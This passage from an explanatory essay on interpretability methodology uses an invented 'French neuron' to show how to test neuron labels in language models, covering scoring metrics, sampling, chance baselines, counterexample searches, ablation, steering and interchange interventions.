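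AUC can also be calculated in reverse, using the label to predict whether the neuron fires. This version fails the extra-labels test instead. Plain accuracy fails both tests, because it depends mostly on the many inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron doesn't fire. If 1 per cent of tokens are French, a neuron that never fires matches the label on 99 per cent of them.

Only five measures passed: F1, IoU, AUPRC, the Pearson correlation between activations and labels, and cosine similarity, which is the same correlation without subtracting the averages. The version of AUPRC that passed also uses the label to predict firing. The version in the table, which is based on the neuron's activations, failed only in the simulation where about half of the inputs had the concept. Doubling the marks in that simulation marks nearly every input, so precision is close to 1 at every threshold. This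 version of AUPRC is therefore poorly suited to a test set that is half French.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as a minimum requirement. They also checked the measures on units whose function was already known, mostly in the final layers of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a unit with a possible label and measured how consistently correct pairings scored higher than wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, the difference in averages 0.70, and precision alone 0.67. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but its result fell sharply in a further test when the researchers added the same constant to every activation. They warn that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently from the final-layer neurons they studied.

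A good score can mislead if the test set has the wrong mixture of text. The neuron for paper titles had an excellent F1, and so does the invented French neuron on a half-French sample. To describe how a neuron behaves on ordinary text, a researcher must use a sample with natural proportions of French and other text, or weight the results to match those proportions.

### Five top examples and five random ones

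Labels written by a language model often come with a score. For the GPT-2 XL labels, GPT-4 read only the label and predicted the neuron's activations on some texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Huang and colleagues explain that this method used ten texts per neuron, five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random.

They give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000" and fit the label. The error can show only if "2001" turns up in at least one of the five random texts. If a share p of all texts contain it, the chance of that is:

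1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the label can get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't activate on half of what the label describes.

The same thing could easily happen to a French neuron. Suppose it is labelled "French" but fires only on French legal text, and 1 per cent of texts are French. The top five examples are all French, and the chance that the random five include any French is about 5 per cent. The reverse error is also easy to miss. If the neuron fires weakly on chemical formulas, which appear in one text in a thousand, they won't be among the top examples and probably won't be among the random ones. A random sample would need about 3,000 texts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with a chemical formula.

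Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness experimentally. Correlation passed both of their tests when they sampled inputs evenly. When they used 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and 25 random ones, it failed the extra-labels test, in which doubling the number of marked inputs lowered the score for only 60 per cent of units. This agrees with the audit by Huang and colleagues, in which labels with scores of at least 0.8 had an average F1 of 0.56.

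The researcher should estimate precision from a sample of the texts on which the neuron fires, and recall from a sample of French texts. Both samples should cover the full range of such texts. If the first includes only texts with very high activations, the precision estimate will apply only to strong activations, and if the second includes only news reports, the recall estimate will apply only to news.

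Researchers can also oversample texts with high activations, as long as they correct for it. Suppose they have a million texts and examine 100 of the 10,000 with the highest activations and 100 of the remaining 990,000. Each text examined from the top group represents 100 texts, and each of the others represents 9,900. Weighting the results by these numbers gives an estimate for the whole collection. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a more refined version, importance sampling, to decide which inputs to show to human raters. This method cut the cost of rating labels in vision models by a factor of about 30 compared with uniform sampling.

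### The best of thousands

A score will overstate how well "French" predicts the neuron's activity if the researcher used the same sample to find the neuron, even if the measure is sound and the sample is representative. Suppose that none of the 12,288 neurons in Pythia-70M has anything to do with French, and that using any one of them to tell whether a text is French is no better than tossing a coin. On 50 French and 50 other texts, a typical neuron would classify about 50 correctly. If the neurons' errors were independent, the best of the 12,288 would classify about 70 correctly by chance. With 10,000 texts, the best would be right only about 52 per cent of the time.

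The remedy is to test the candidate on texts that weren't used to choose it. The neuron that scored well by chance would then drop back to about 50 per cent, while a real French neuron would keep most of its score. Gurnee and colleagues calculated F1 on separate test data, but when comparing model sizes they reported the highest test score from any layer. Picking the highest score is another round of selection, though it probably has little effect when the test set is large.

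The final test should include French from more than one source, such as novels, recipes and online forums. If all the data came from parliamentary speeches, a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would still look like a French neuron, even on speeches held out for testing.

Researchers can also select among labels. Someone who tries 1,000 labels on one neuron will probably find one that fits the sample better than it fits other text. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives a limit on this gap that depends on the number of candidate labels and on how quickly the measure converges as the sample grows.

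Researchers still need to compare a neuron's score on new data with a baseline. The average score of randomly chosen neurons is too low a standard for a neuron picked from thousands. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend repeating the analysis on a model with random weights or on data with shuffled labels. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

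Shuffling the language labels breaks their connection to the texts, so the best neuron's score on shuffled labels shows how high a neuron can score by chance. The researcher should shuffle the labels by document, because tokens from the same document are not independent, and should search all the neurons again after each shuffle.

A harder test is to compare the candidate with neurons in an untrained copy of the model, which has random weights. French and English texts contain different tokens, so some of these neurons will happen to be more active on common French tokens such as "les" and "est". If the best of them separates the languages as well as the candidate does, the candidate's score is no evidence that training produced a French neuron.

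Méloux and colleagues ran this comparison on BERT, an older language model. They trained classifiers on each layer's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer did better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 20 copies of the model with random weights. On identifying parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the random copies. These classifiers used whole layers, so the results don't show how well the best single neuron in a random model would do.

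To turn such a comparison into a significance test, the researcher counts how many of the random runs score at least as high as the real model:

p = (1 + number of random runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random runs)

With 20 random runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a candidate that beats all 20 only just passes the usual 5 per cent threshold.

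## Searching for counterexamples

Comparisons with shuffled labels and untrained models show whether chance could explain a neuron's score, but not whether "French" is the right label. A neuron for Romance languages or for accented letters could also score higher than all of these baselines. To choose between such labels, a researcher has to look for counterexamples, meaning non-French text that activates the neuron and French text that doesn't.

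Random text contains few counterexamples, even when the label is badly wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to all Romance languages, and one text in 500 in a mostly English collection is in a Romance language other than French. A random sample of 500 texts then contains, on average, only one that could show whether "French" or "Romance language" is the better label. A researcher who instead collects 100 texts each in Spanish, Catalan and Italian has 300 texts that could do so.

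### Rival labels

For each rival label, the researcher needs inputs for which the rival and "French" predict different responses. The examples in this table are invented.

| Rival label | Only the rival predicts firing | Only "French" predicts firing |
|---|---|---|
| Any Romance language | El tren surt a les vuit. (Catalan) | none |
| Any text not in English | Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr. (German) | none |
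| Accented letters | Szép estét kívánok. (Hungarian) | Le chat dort sur le lit. |
| Frequent word pieces, such as "on" and "page" | Please chat on the main page. | Il dort sous un arbre. |
| Parliamentary style | Madam President, I thank the rapporteur. | Coupez les oignons en morceaux. |
| France as a topic | Lyon lies south of Dijon. | Tokyo compte des millions d'habitants. |

The neuron might instead respond to Romance languages or to any text not in English. Both categories include French, so only the neuron's response to other languages can count against these explanations. Catalan is a particularly hard test because it shares short, common words such as "les", "de" and "que" with French.

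Each row needs many sentences, since a single one may activate the neuron for some other reason. The comparison text also has to be neither too similar to the target text nor too different from it. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that detects politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, the search can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for all political content. If the dataset contains politicians' names and random tokens, it can't distinguish that neuron from one for people, because few random tokens are about people. Similarly, comparing French with Spanish can't rule out a neuron for France as a topic if only the French texts discuss France, and comparing French with random English text rules out almost no other explanations.

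If a neuron goes silent when accents are stripped from French text, the cause may be the tokeniser, which may split "ete" into different and more unusual pieces than "été". Verma and colleagues made two Latin-letter versions of their Hindi text, one with accent marks and one without, and LAPE selected largely different neurons for the two. Spanish kept more of its neurons than the languages written in other scripts did, so French neurons may survive losing their accents fairly well. French sentences that have no accents to strip, like the table's sentence about the cat, avoid the problem.

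### The same sentence in translation

Translation pairs hold the subject of a text constant while the language changes. Verma and colleagues took theirs from FLORES+, a dataset that gives the same sentences in many languages. To test a candidate French neuron, a researcher can subtract its activation on the Spanish version of each sentence from its activation on the French version. The differences will be close to zero if the neuron responds to France as a topic, and nearly all positive if it responds to French.

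The researcher can also choose half of the sentences from texts about France and half from texts about somewhere else. The table shows invented average activations for three kinds of neuron.

| Text | Responds to the French language | Responds to France | Responds only to French text about France |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, about France | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| French, about Japan | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
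| English, about France | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| English, about Japan | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The text in the two middle rows distinguishes the three neurons, but French and English newspapers consist mostly of text like that in the top and bottom rows, where the neurons look identical.

Pairs of French and English sentences can't rule out that the neuron responds to Romance languages or accented letters, so the set of sentences should include translations into Spanish, Catalan and a non-Romance language with accented letters, such as Hungarian. Translated French tends to differ from text originally written in French, for example in word order and choice of idiom, so a neuron that passes the test with translated sentences should also be checked on original French text.

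### Silence on French

A researcher who looks only for unwanted firing will miss a label that is too broad. The French in test collections is mostly edited prose, so the places to look for silence are those where French looks different:

- slang and text messages, such as "J'suis crevé, on se capte demain" (I'm knackered, let's meet tomorrow)
- comments in computer code, such as "renvoie la somme des deux listes" (returns the sum of the two lists)
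- verse, with its short lines and inverted word order
- signs in capitals, such as "SORTIE DE SECOURS" (emergency exit), which the tokeniser splits differently from lower-case text

Gurnee and colleagues report that many of their neurons for programming languages do not fire inside a comment, although the comment is part of the program. Similarly, a French neuron might not fire on a French comment because the surrounding text is code.

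Huang and colleagues built a separate test set for each kind of error. To check whether a neuron failed to fire on text that fitted its label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence containing each one. To check whether it fired on text that did not fit, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fitted the label. They tested 300 neurons sampled from the 0.6 per cent with the best-scoring labels. On average, a neuron fired on 64 per cent of the text that fitted its label, and only half of the firings they tested were on text that fitted it. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on a mention of Thursday.

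They checked the sentences by hand and judged over 95 per cent of them valid. Most mistakes concerned labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it reads tokens instead of letters. For a French neuron, a short program can check for accents more reliably.

### Sentences that change language

In "She opened the letter et lut la première phrase", the language changes to French after "letter". A neuron that responds to individual French words should become active at "et" or "lut". A neuron that responds to the language of the passage might become active a few words later, and might stay active for a while if the sentence returns to English.

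The evidence for such a delay is limited. Deng and colleagues found that their French features were less active on a French noun after Spanish words, but they used only five simple sentences per language, all written by GPT-4o and all ending in the noun. Because nothing follows the noun, the test can show that context affects the features, but not how many French words it takes to overcome that effect. A researcher should record every token after the switch and decide beforehand which ones count as French.

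*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen family of models, examined cases in which a model unexpectedly switched to Chinese while writing. In all five models, the input to a Chinese feature, measured before the step that sets low values to zero, rose gradually over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch. If a French neuron behaved similarly, it might fire on the last few English words before a model starts writing French. Those firings would be counterexamples to the claim that the neuron fires only on French text, but they would also suggest that it helps to prepare French output. It therefore makes sense to count them separately from firings on English text that continues in English.

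### Labels that changed with the data

Three published cases show how much a label can depend on the text or pictures in the test.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT by reading the ten sentences in each of four datasets that most strongly activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have been quite different for each dataset.

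Across the four datasets, the neurons studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. To check that they weren't imagining patterns, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random ten. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ten sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the random sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the top-ten sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons. A consistent theme in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron means anything in particular.

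Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which differ so much that a simple classifier can tell from BERT's vectors which dataset a sentence came from. Sentences with similar content also have similar vectors, so the sentences at the extreme end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Some sentences are extreme in many directions, such as a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons.

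These "neurons" are entries in the final vector BERT uses to represent a whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer. The lesson about datasets probably applies to MLP neurons too, but the percentages may not.

In the vision example, from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) automatically labelled 123 neurons in a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labelled each neuron twice, once using ADE20k, a set of about 20,000 pictures, and once using Pascal, a set of about 10,000. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

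The difference in content between the two datasets is a more likely cause of the conflicting labels than polysemanticity. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. If a polysemantic neuron responded to both pool tables and horses, each label would be half right, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron's score for the label from the other dataset usually fell below the threshold for counting as a match. They recommend test data that resemble the model's training data. For a language model, that would mean a broad sample of web text. Rare rivals are hardest to find in such a sample, so testers need both a broad sample and sets built for particular rivals.

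More text of the same general kind can also change a label. Gurnee and colleagues first studied the Pythia-70M neuron 70M.L1.N111 on 300 million tokens from a part of The Pile, the model's training collection, that was held back for testing. German words beginning with "Schönhe" dominated the neuron's top 20 examples only when they ran the model on 10 billion tokens from the training part.

The smaller sample is 3 per cent of the size of the larger one. If both have the same mixture of text, the smaller sample should contain on average only 0.6 examples as strong as the top 20 from the larger one. A small sample could similarly miss a French neuron's strongest trigger if that trigger is a rare string in another language.

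### The "reasoning" features

The most thorough published search of this kind concerns reasoning, which is even harder to define than French. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a method many earlier studies used. It compares SAE features on 1,000 texts containing step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, and keeps the 100 features whose activations differ most. It repeats this in 22 configurations, which vary the model, layer, source of reasoning texts and feature-ranking method.

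Text that works through a problem also contains a lot of phrases like "wait", "first" and "let us consider". A feature that responds to those phrases would rank just as high as one that responds to reasoning. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues inserted such phrases into text without reasoning:

1. For each feature, find the tokens and short phrases on which it is most active in the reasoning texts.
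2. Take 500 web texts of 64 tokens and record the feature's highest activation in each.
3. Insert a few of its top tokens into web texts, usually three, and record the highest activation again. Try eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them through the text.
4. Express the rise as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Keep the largest of the eight results.

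In the 14 main configurations, 45 to 90 per cent of the features were more active after the insertion, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. Between 23 and 66 per cent had a large effect, with d of at least 0.8. Effects were weaker in the older Gemma-2 models, where 43 to 56 per cent of the features responded and at most 8 per cent responded strongly. The comparison texts had no insertions, so some of the smaller effects could come from stray words disrupting the text.

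Ma and colleagues then ran another test on up to 20 features per configuration from those that did not react to inserted tokens. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some texts that strongly activated the feature, and asked for a hypothesis about what it detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that matched the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation rose above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini could try again for up to ten rounds, until it had three counterexamples of each kind.

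One feature was highly active on a first-person solution to a subtraction problem about a girl who gives away four of her seven stickers. The solution began by stating what the writer needed to do. The feature was inactive on a paraphrase that kept the subtraction but removed "I". It was strongly active on a first-person passage about stocking a break room with coffee, which used words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature seems to respond to a style of writing rather than to subtraction.

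None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations, or the 126 in the additional ones, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Two rounds were enough for most features. A supplementary check covered steering for only three features. Steering two of them caused large drops in accuracy on a science test, although the paper describes the effects as minimal.

The result of zero depends partly on Gemini's judgment, since Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. Some of its texts "without reasoning" describe how the writer plans to review a novel, which many people would call reasoning. The counterexamples still show that these features closely follow certain phrasings. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the models lack representations of reasoning. Reasoning may be represented across many features, or mixed with phrasing in a single one.

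They also give a mathematical reason to expect such features from a sparse autoencoder. They model the activation vector on reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector, spread evenly over many other directions, for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. To keep the number of active features low, a common training method penalises the size of the coefficients. In this model, a penalty of strength λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero.

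Suppose a and b are both 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.2. The autoencoder reduces the cue's coefficient from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1, so most become zero, and only about 1 per cent of their combined squared size is left. For French, the cue might be a few very common words, and what is mostly lost might be the variety of French vocabulary and grammar. Ordinary neurons are not subject to this penalty, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly, but the tests still apply.

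### The same tests on a French neuron

For French, token insertion is more informative when the inserted token is also an English word. Suppose the neuron's top tokens are "dans", "était" and "pour", and it fires when a researcher inserts all three into an English text. This is evidence against the neuron detecting passages in French, but not against it detecting French words, because the text now contains some. "Pour" is also an English word, so if the neuron fires on it in "pour the milk", it is responding to the token whatever the language.

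A good comparison is the same English text with three insertions that are not among the neuron's top tokens, such as rarer French words and random English ones. If all the French words activate the neuron and the English ones don't, the neuron is not tied to a handful of word pieces. If the English words also activate it, it may be responding to the break in the sentence.

A language model can then search for less obvious patterns. It might find that the neuron is most active after a shortened word and an apostrophe, as in "l'hiver" (the winter), and propose that the neuron detects this construction. To test this, it could write Italian sentences with "l'acqua" and English ones with "D'Arcy", and rewrite "L'hiver arrive" without an apostrophe, as "Le froid revient" (the cold is coming back). If the neuron fired on the Italian and English sentences but not on the rewritten French, that would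 be strong evidence that it detects the construction. In *SAGE* (2025), a language-model agent runs a similar cycle, testing several explanations of an SAE feature and revising them.

Someone who reads French should check these texts, since a paraphrase in bad French would not test the neuron well. Using the same firing threshold as in the earlier measurements also helps. Ma and colleagues' cut-off of half the maximum, for instance, would exclude weak firings on Spanish.

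A search like this can show that exceptions exist and what they have in common. It doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary text, because the researcher or the language model chose inputs that were likely to be exceptions. A neuron that responds to apostrophes, for example, might still have a precision of 95 per cent for French in a natural sample.

### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a counterexample is informative only to the extent that the search could have found one. For random samples, the calculation is simple. Suppose the neuron fires on a share f of all non-French texts. The chance that it fires on none of n independent texts is

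(1 − f)ⁿ

If a neuron fires on none of n independent non-French texts, the 95 per cent upper bound on its firing rate for such texts is approximately 3/n. For 10,000 texts, the bound is about 0.03 per cent. A higher rate is possible, but the chance of the neuron firing on none of the texts would then be less than 5 per cent.

A bound of 0.03 per cent allows up to 300 firings in a million texts. A sample of 10,000 texts will also probably miss rarer triggers. If one text in a million activates the neuron, the chance that none of the 10,000 does is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or 99 per cent. The researcher would need about three million texts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once. Yet in a collection of a billion texts, it would occur about a thousand times.

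The texts have to be independent. Ten thousand sentences from 50 books are closer to 50 observations than to 10,000 if each book keeps to one subject and style. With 50 observations, the bound is about 6 per cent.

Targeted samples give much tighter bounds for rival explanations the researcher has already thought of. If one non-French text in 2,000 is in Catalan, a random sample of 10,000 contains about five Catalan texts. If the neuron fires on none of the five, its firing rate on Catalan could still be as high as 45 per cent. Testing 200 Catalan texts, chosen at random from a varied collection, lowers the bound to 1.5 per cent if the neuron fires on none of them. With 200 texts for each of six rivals, the bound is about 2.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence for all six together.

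These formulas don't apply to counterexamples written by a language model. The model's attempts aren't a random sample from any population, so 50 failed attempts can't be used to estimate a rate. The failures are stronger evidence for the label if the same procedure has exposed wrong labels on other neurons. A researcher can test the procedure on a neuron known to respond to all Romance languages but labeled "French", and see whether it finds the error.

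Gurnee and colleagues advise reading the top examples from text unlikely to contain French, which is probably the best available way to find triggers that nobody has thought of. Reading the strongest activations in a million recipes or computer programs, for example, can reveal a trigger that a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss. It won't reveal a trigger that produces only weak activations.

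### How many exceptions a label can survive

Almost any careful search will find some exceptions, and researchers disagree about what they mean for the label. On Huang and colleagues' strict reading, "French neuron" is false if even one French name in an English speech activates the neuron, although the error rate still shows how close the label is to being true. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that in some sense "these exceptions prove the rule", because a French name is obviously related to the neuron's main role.

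The strict reading makes it clear to everyone when a label has failed. It also suits someone who wants to rely on the label, for instance to switch off a model's French without touching anything else. But hardly any neuron could meet that standard, partly because the categories are vague. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003, and they left ambiguous sentences out of their tests. It is just as unclear whether "fait accompli" in an English sentence is French text, so firing on that phrase is hardly enough to refute the label.

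The more tolerant view matches how people use most words for categories. But it can make the label too easy to defend, because almost any firing can be linked to France somehow. For example, "France as a topic" predicts firing on French names at least as well as "French" does, so those firings support the language label only if further tests favour it. One could compare the neuron's response to an English sentence about the Sun King moving his court, which concerns France but contains no French words, with its response to one about a dentist in Ohio called Jean-Pierre. If the neuron fires only on the dentist's name, it is responding to the French words rather than to the country.

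A researcher can also amend the label to "French text, and French names in other languages". The amended label implies that the neuron will fire on "Jean-Pierre" in German and Finnish sentences too, and the researcher should test this on text that wasn't used to amend the label. Otherwise the researcher could add a clause after every failure until the label fits all the texts examined so far but can't be used to predict how the neuron will respond to new text.

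The kind of exception matters more than the number. If a neuron has ten known exceptions and all are French names, one amendment to the label covers them. If the ten include chemical formulas, recipes and web addresses, the neuron is probably polysemantic, and "French" describes only one of the things that activate it.

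## Testing whether the model uses the neuron

Even a neuron that detects French well may have no effect on the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the neuron, the researcher has to change its activation while the model is running and see what happens to the output.

### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the two in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, older models trained on many languages. They use "neuron" for each of the 768 numbers that represent a word at a given layer. These numbers are entries in the vector that passes between layers, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

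Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 entries by how much each one reveals about a grammatical property, such as gender, number or tense. One ranking used the weights of a linear classifier. Another added entries one at a time, choosing whichever most improved a probabilistic classifier. A much simpler ranking used the difference between an entry's average values on, for instance, singular and plural words. They then changed the top entries and checked which word the model predicted. If the property was tense, changing "makes" to "made" counted as a success, but changing it to "prepared" did not.

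The probabilistic classifier's ranking was the best for predicting a property from a few entries, but usually the worst for changing the model's output. For French number in the second layer of multilingual BERT, changing 150 entries from this ranking produced the right word with the wrong number in 9 per cent of predictions. Changing 60 entries from the ranking by average difference did so in 25 per cent of predictions.

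The way Antverg and Belinkov changed the entries mattered even more. They could usually set about 400 of the 768 entries to zero in the second layer, and 200 to 300 in the seventh and twelfth, without making the model's predictions worse. For Spanish gender in the second layer, zeroing the top 50 entries by average difference made only 1 per cent of predictions wrong, and none of these errors changed only the gender. But when they shifted the same 50 entries towards their averages for the other gender, 49 per cent of predictions were wrong, and in 37 per cent only the gender had changed. Someone who tried only zeroing would have concluded that these entries had almost nothing to do with how the model handles gender.

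### Choosing the behaviour in advance

The claim that the model uses a neuron for French can refer to several behaviours, which need different tests.

| Proposed role | Text to run | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting French text | French novels, recipes and forum posts | Next-token loss |
| Choosing the output language | Questions that normally get a French answer | Share of answers in French |
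| French agreement | "Les clés de la maison" (the keys of the house) | Preference for "sont" (are) over "est" (is) |

The researcher should choose the measurement and predict the direction of the change before running the experiment. With 20 independent measurements and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem to change even if the neuron affects none of them.

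Average loss can hide an effect on verb agreement. Suppose the intact model gives "sont" a probability of 0.30 and "est" 0.05, and removing the neuron changes these to 0.20 and 0.10. The preference for "sont", measured as the logarithm of the ratio, drops from 1.79 to 0.69. The loss on that token rises from 1.20 to 1.61. If one token in 50 is a verb like this, the average loss over the text rises by just 0.008.

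A single neuron probably has a limited effect on subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement test.

### What to put in the neuron's place

To ablate a neuron, a researcher can replace its activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on some other text.

Setting the activation to zero makes sense if zero means that the neuron carries no signal. This is roughly true of a neuron that stays close to zero on everything except French. But if a neuron has an activation of 5 on French and 2 on English, later layers may rely on the constant 2, and zeroing removes that as well. If a neuron has an activation of 0 on French and −0.2 on other text, zeroing it on French text changes nothing, even though later layers may well respond to the difference.

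Replacing the neuron's activation with its average preserves the constant part of the activation, but the result depends on the text used to calculate the average. The English average removes the difference between French and English, while the French average keeps that difference and removes only the variation between French tokens. Quirke and colleagues ablated their German neurons using the average on English text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses the average over all languages except the target.

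Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen token from another text, so the neuron always has a value that it takes in normal use. The researcher needs to average over many draws because the results vary between them. The other texts must not be in French, or the new value may carry the same French signal as the old one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on a single scale. They apply it to pairs of true and false statements, but it works equally well for a French sentence and its English translation:

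dose = (2 × new value − French value − English value) / (French value − English value)

A dose of 1 leaves the French value unchanged, −1 replaces it with the English value, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. The table shows these doses for a neuron whose activation is 5 on the French sentence and 2 on the English one.

| Replacement | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Average over equal amounts of French and English | 3.5 | 0 |
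| Average on English | 2 | −1 |
| Value from one random English token | 1 | −1.67 |
| Zero | 0 | −2.33 |

If the activations for another pair of sentences were 3 and 2.5, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of −11. Zeroing the neuron is therefore a much stronger intervention on some sentences than on others, and it is strongest when the neuron's activations for the two languages differ least. To avoid this, the researcher can choose several doses between 1 and −1 and measure how the output changes across them.

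### Raising the activation

Steering tests the label in the other direction. The researcher runs the model on English text and sets the neuron to a value typical of French. If the model uses the neuron to recognise French, French continuations should become more likely.

It matters which French continuations become more likely. After "The train leaves at eight", the steered model might predict "heures", which fits the sentence. Or it might make "de", "la" and "les" slightly more likely after every word, whether or not they fit. In that case the neuron probably just promotes common French tokens through its output weights, and the rest of the model still processes the text as English.

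The size of the change needs the same care as in ablation. Suppose the neuron averages 4 on French and 0.1 on English. Adding the difference of 3.9 on English text brings the neuron to its usual French level. Antverg and Belinkov, in experiments on gender, number and tense, moved the top-ranked entry by eight times the difference between its averages, and lower-ranked entries by less. They chose this factor after trying values from 1 to 12, because smaller factors changed the property less often and larger ones caused more unrelated errors. Using the same factor for the French neuron would add 31.2, which could push it far above any activation it has on real text.

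Steering may fail because the unit's label is wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE features have a surprisingly strong effect on a model's predictions when they are labelled by a different method from Neuronpedia's. With the new labels, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a standard method that adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights. An SAE feature labelled "French" might therefore fail a steering test because it influences something other than French.

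### Swapping values between French and English

An interchange intervention combines removal and steering. The model reads one input, but the neuron has the activation that it had on another. Huang and colleagues state the condition that a correctly labelled neuron should meet as an equation:

τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

Here M is the model, b is the base input, s is the source input, and z is the activation of neuron a on the source. The function τ picks out the behaviour of interest from everything the model computes. The left side is the model's behaviour on the base input when the neuron is set to its value from the source, and the right side is the model's normal behaviour on the source. In their example, the model runs on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron set to its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001.

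For a French neuron, suppose the base is "The opposite of hot is", which the model continues with "cold", and the source is "Le contraire de petit est" (the opposite of small is), which it continues with "grand" (big). The behaviour τ is the language of the next word. The neuron's activation is 0.1 on the base and 4 on the source, so the researcher changes it to 4 on the base.

| Next word after the swap | Interpretation |
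|---|---|
| cold | The neuron's value did not determine the language |
| froid (cold) | The language changed and the meaning stayed the same |
| grand | The meaning changed too, so the neuron carries more than the language |
| de (of) | The swap may only promote common French words |

"Froid", "grand" and "de" would all meet the condition because τ records only the language, so the researcher has to read the output as well as count the successes. The reverse swap, from English into French, should produce "big".

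The success rate also depends on how the researcher pairs the inputs, because only pairs in different languages are informative. If half of the prompts are French and the pairs are random, about half of the pairs will be in the same language. These pairs meet the condition even if the model ignores the neuron, so the success rate is about 50 per cent even for a useless neuron.

Another difficulty is that French appears in every word of a prompt, while a year appears in only one place. If the researcher changes the neuron only on the last token, attention layers can still use earlier tokens to detect that the text is English. Changing it on every token is a stronger test. The two prompts may have different numbers of tokens, so the simplest way to do this is to set the neuron to its average activation on the French prompt each time.

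According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), *causal scrubbing* replaces activations with those from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks that the model behaves as before. If the neuron represents only the fact that the text is French, its value on a French recipe should work just as well in a French novel. If this swap makes the model noticeably worse at predicting the novel, the neuron must also carry something that differs between the texts, perhaps the part of speech or the style.

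### Necessary or sufficient

The same survey defines two properties of a circuit, a group of connected components that produce some behaviour. A circuit is causally necessary if removing it makes the behaviour worse. It is causally sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour while everything outside it has values from a different input.

Ablating a neuron on French text tests whether it is necessary. Setting it to its French value during a run on English text comes close to testing whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results, as in this simplified example where neurons A and B are both active on French and inactive on English.

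| How the model chooses its language | A ablated on French | A raised on English |
|---|---|---|
| French if A or B is active | French | French |
| French only if A and B are both active | English | English |
| French if A is active | English | French |
| Ignores A | French | English |

In the first row, ablation alone would suggest that the model doesn't use A, because B is enough to keep the output in French. In the second row, steering alone would suggest the same, because A can't produce French without B. The researcher needs both tests to distinguish these cases from one where the model doesn't use A at all.

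A model's reliance on a neuron is usually a matter of degree. Removing the French neuron from Pythia-70M raised the loss on French by 8 per cent, so the neuron is useful to the model but not indispensable.

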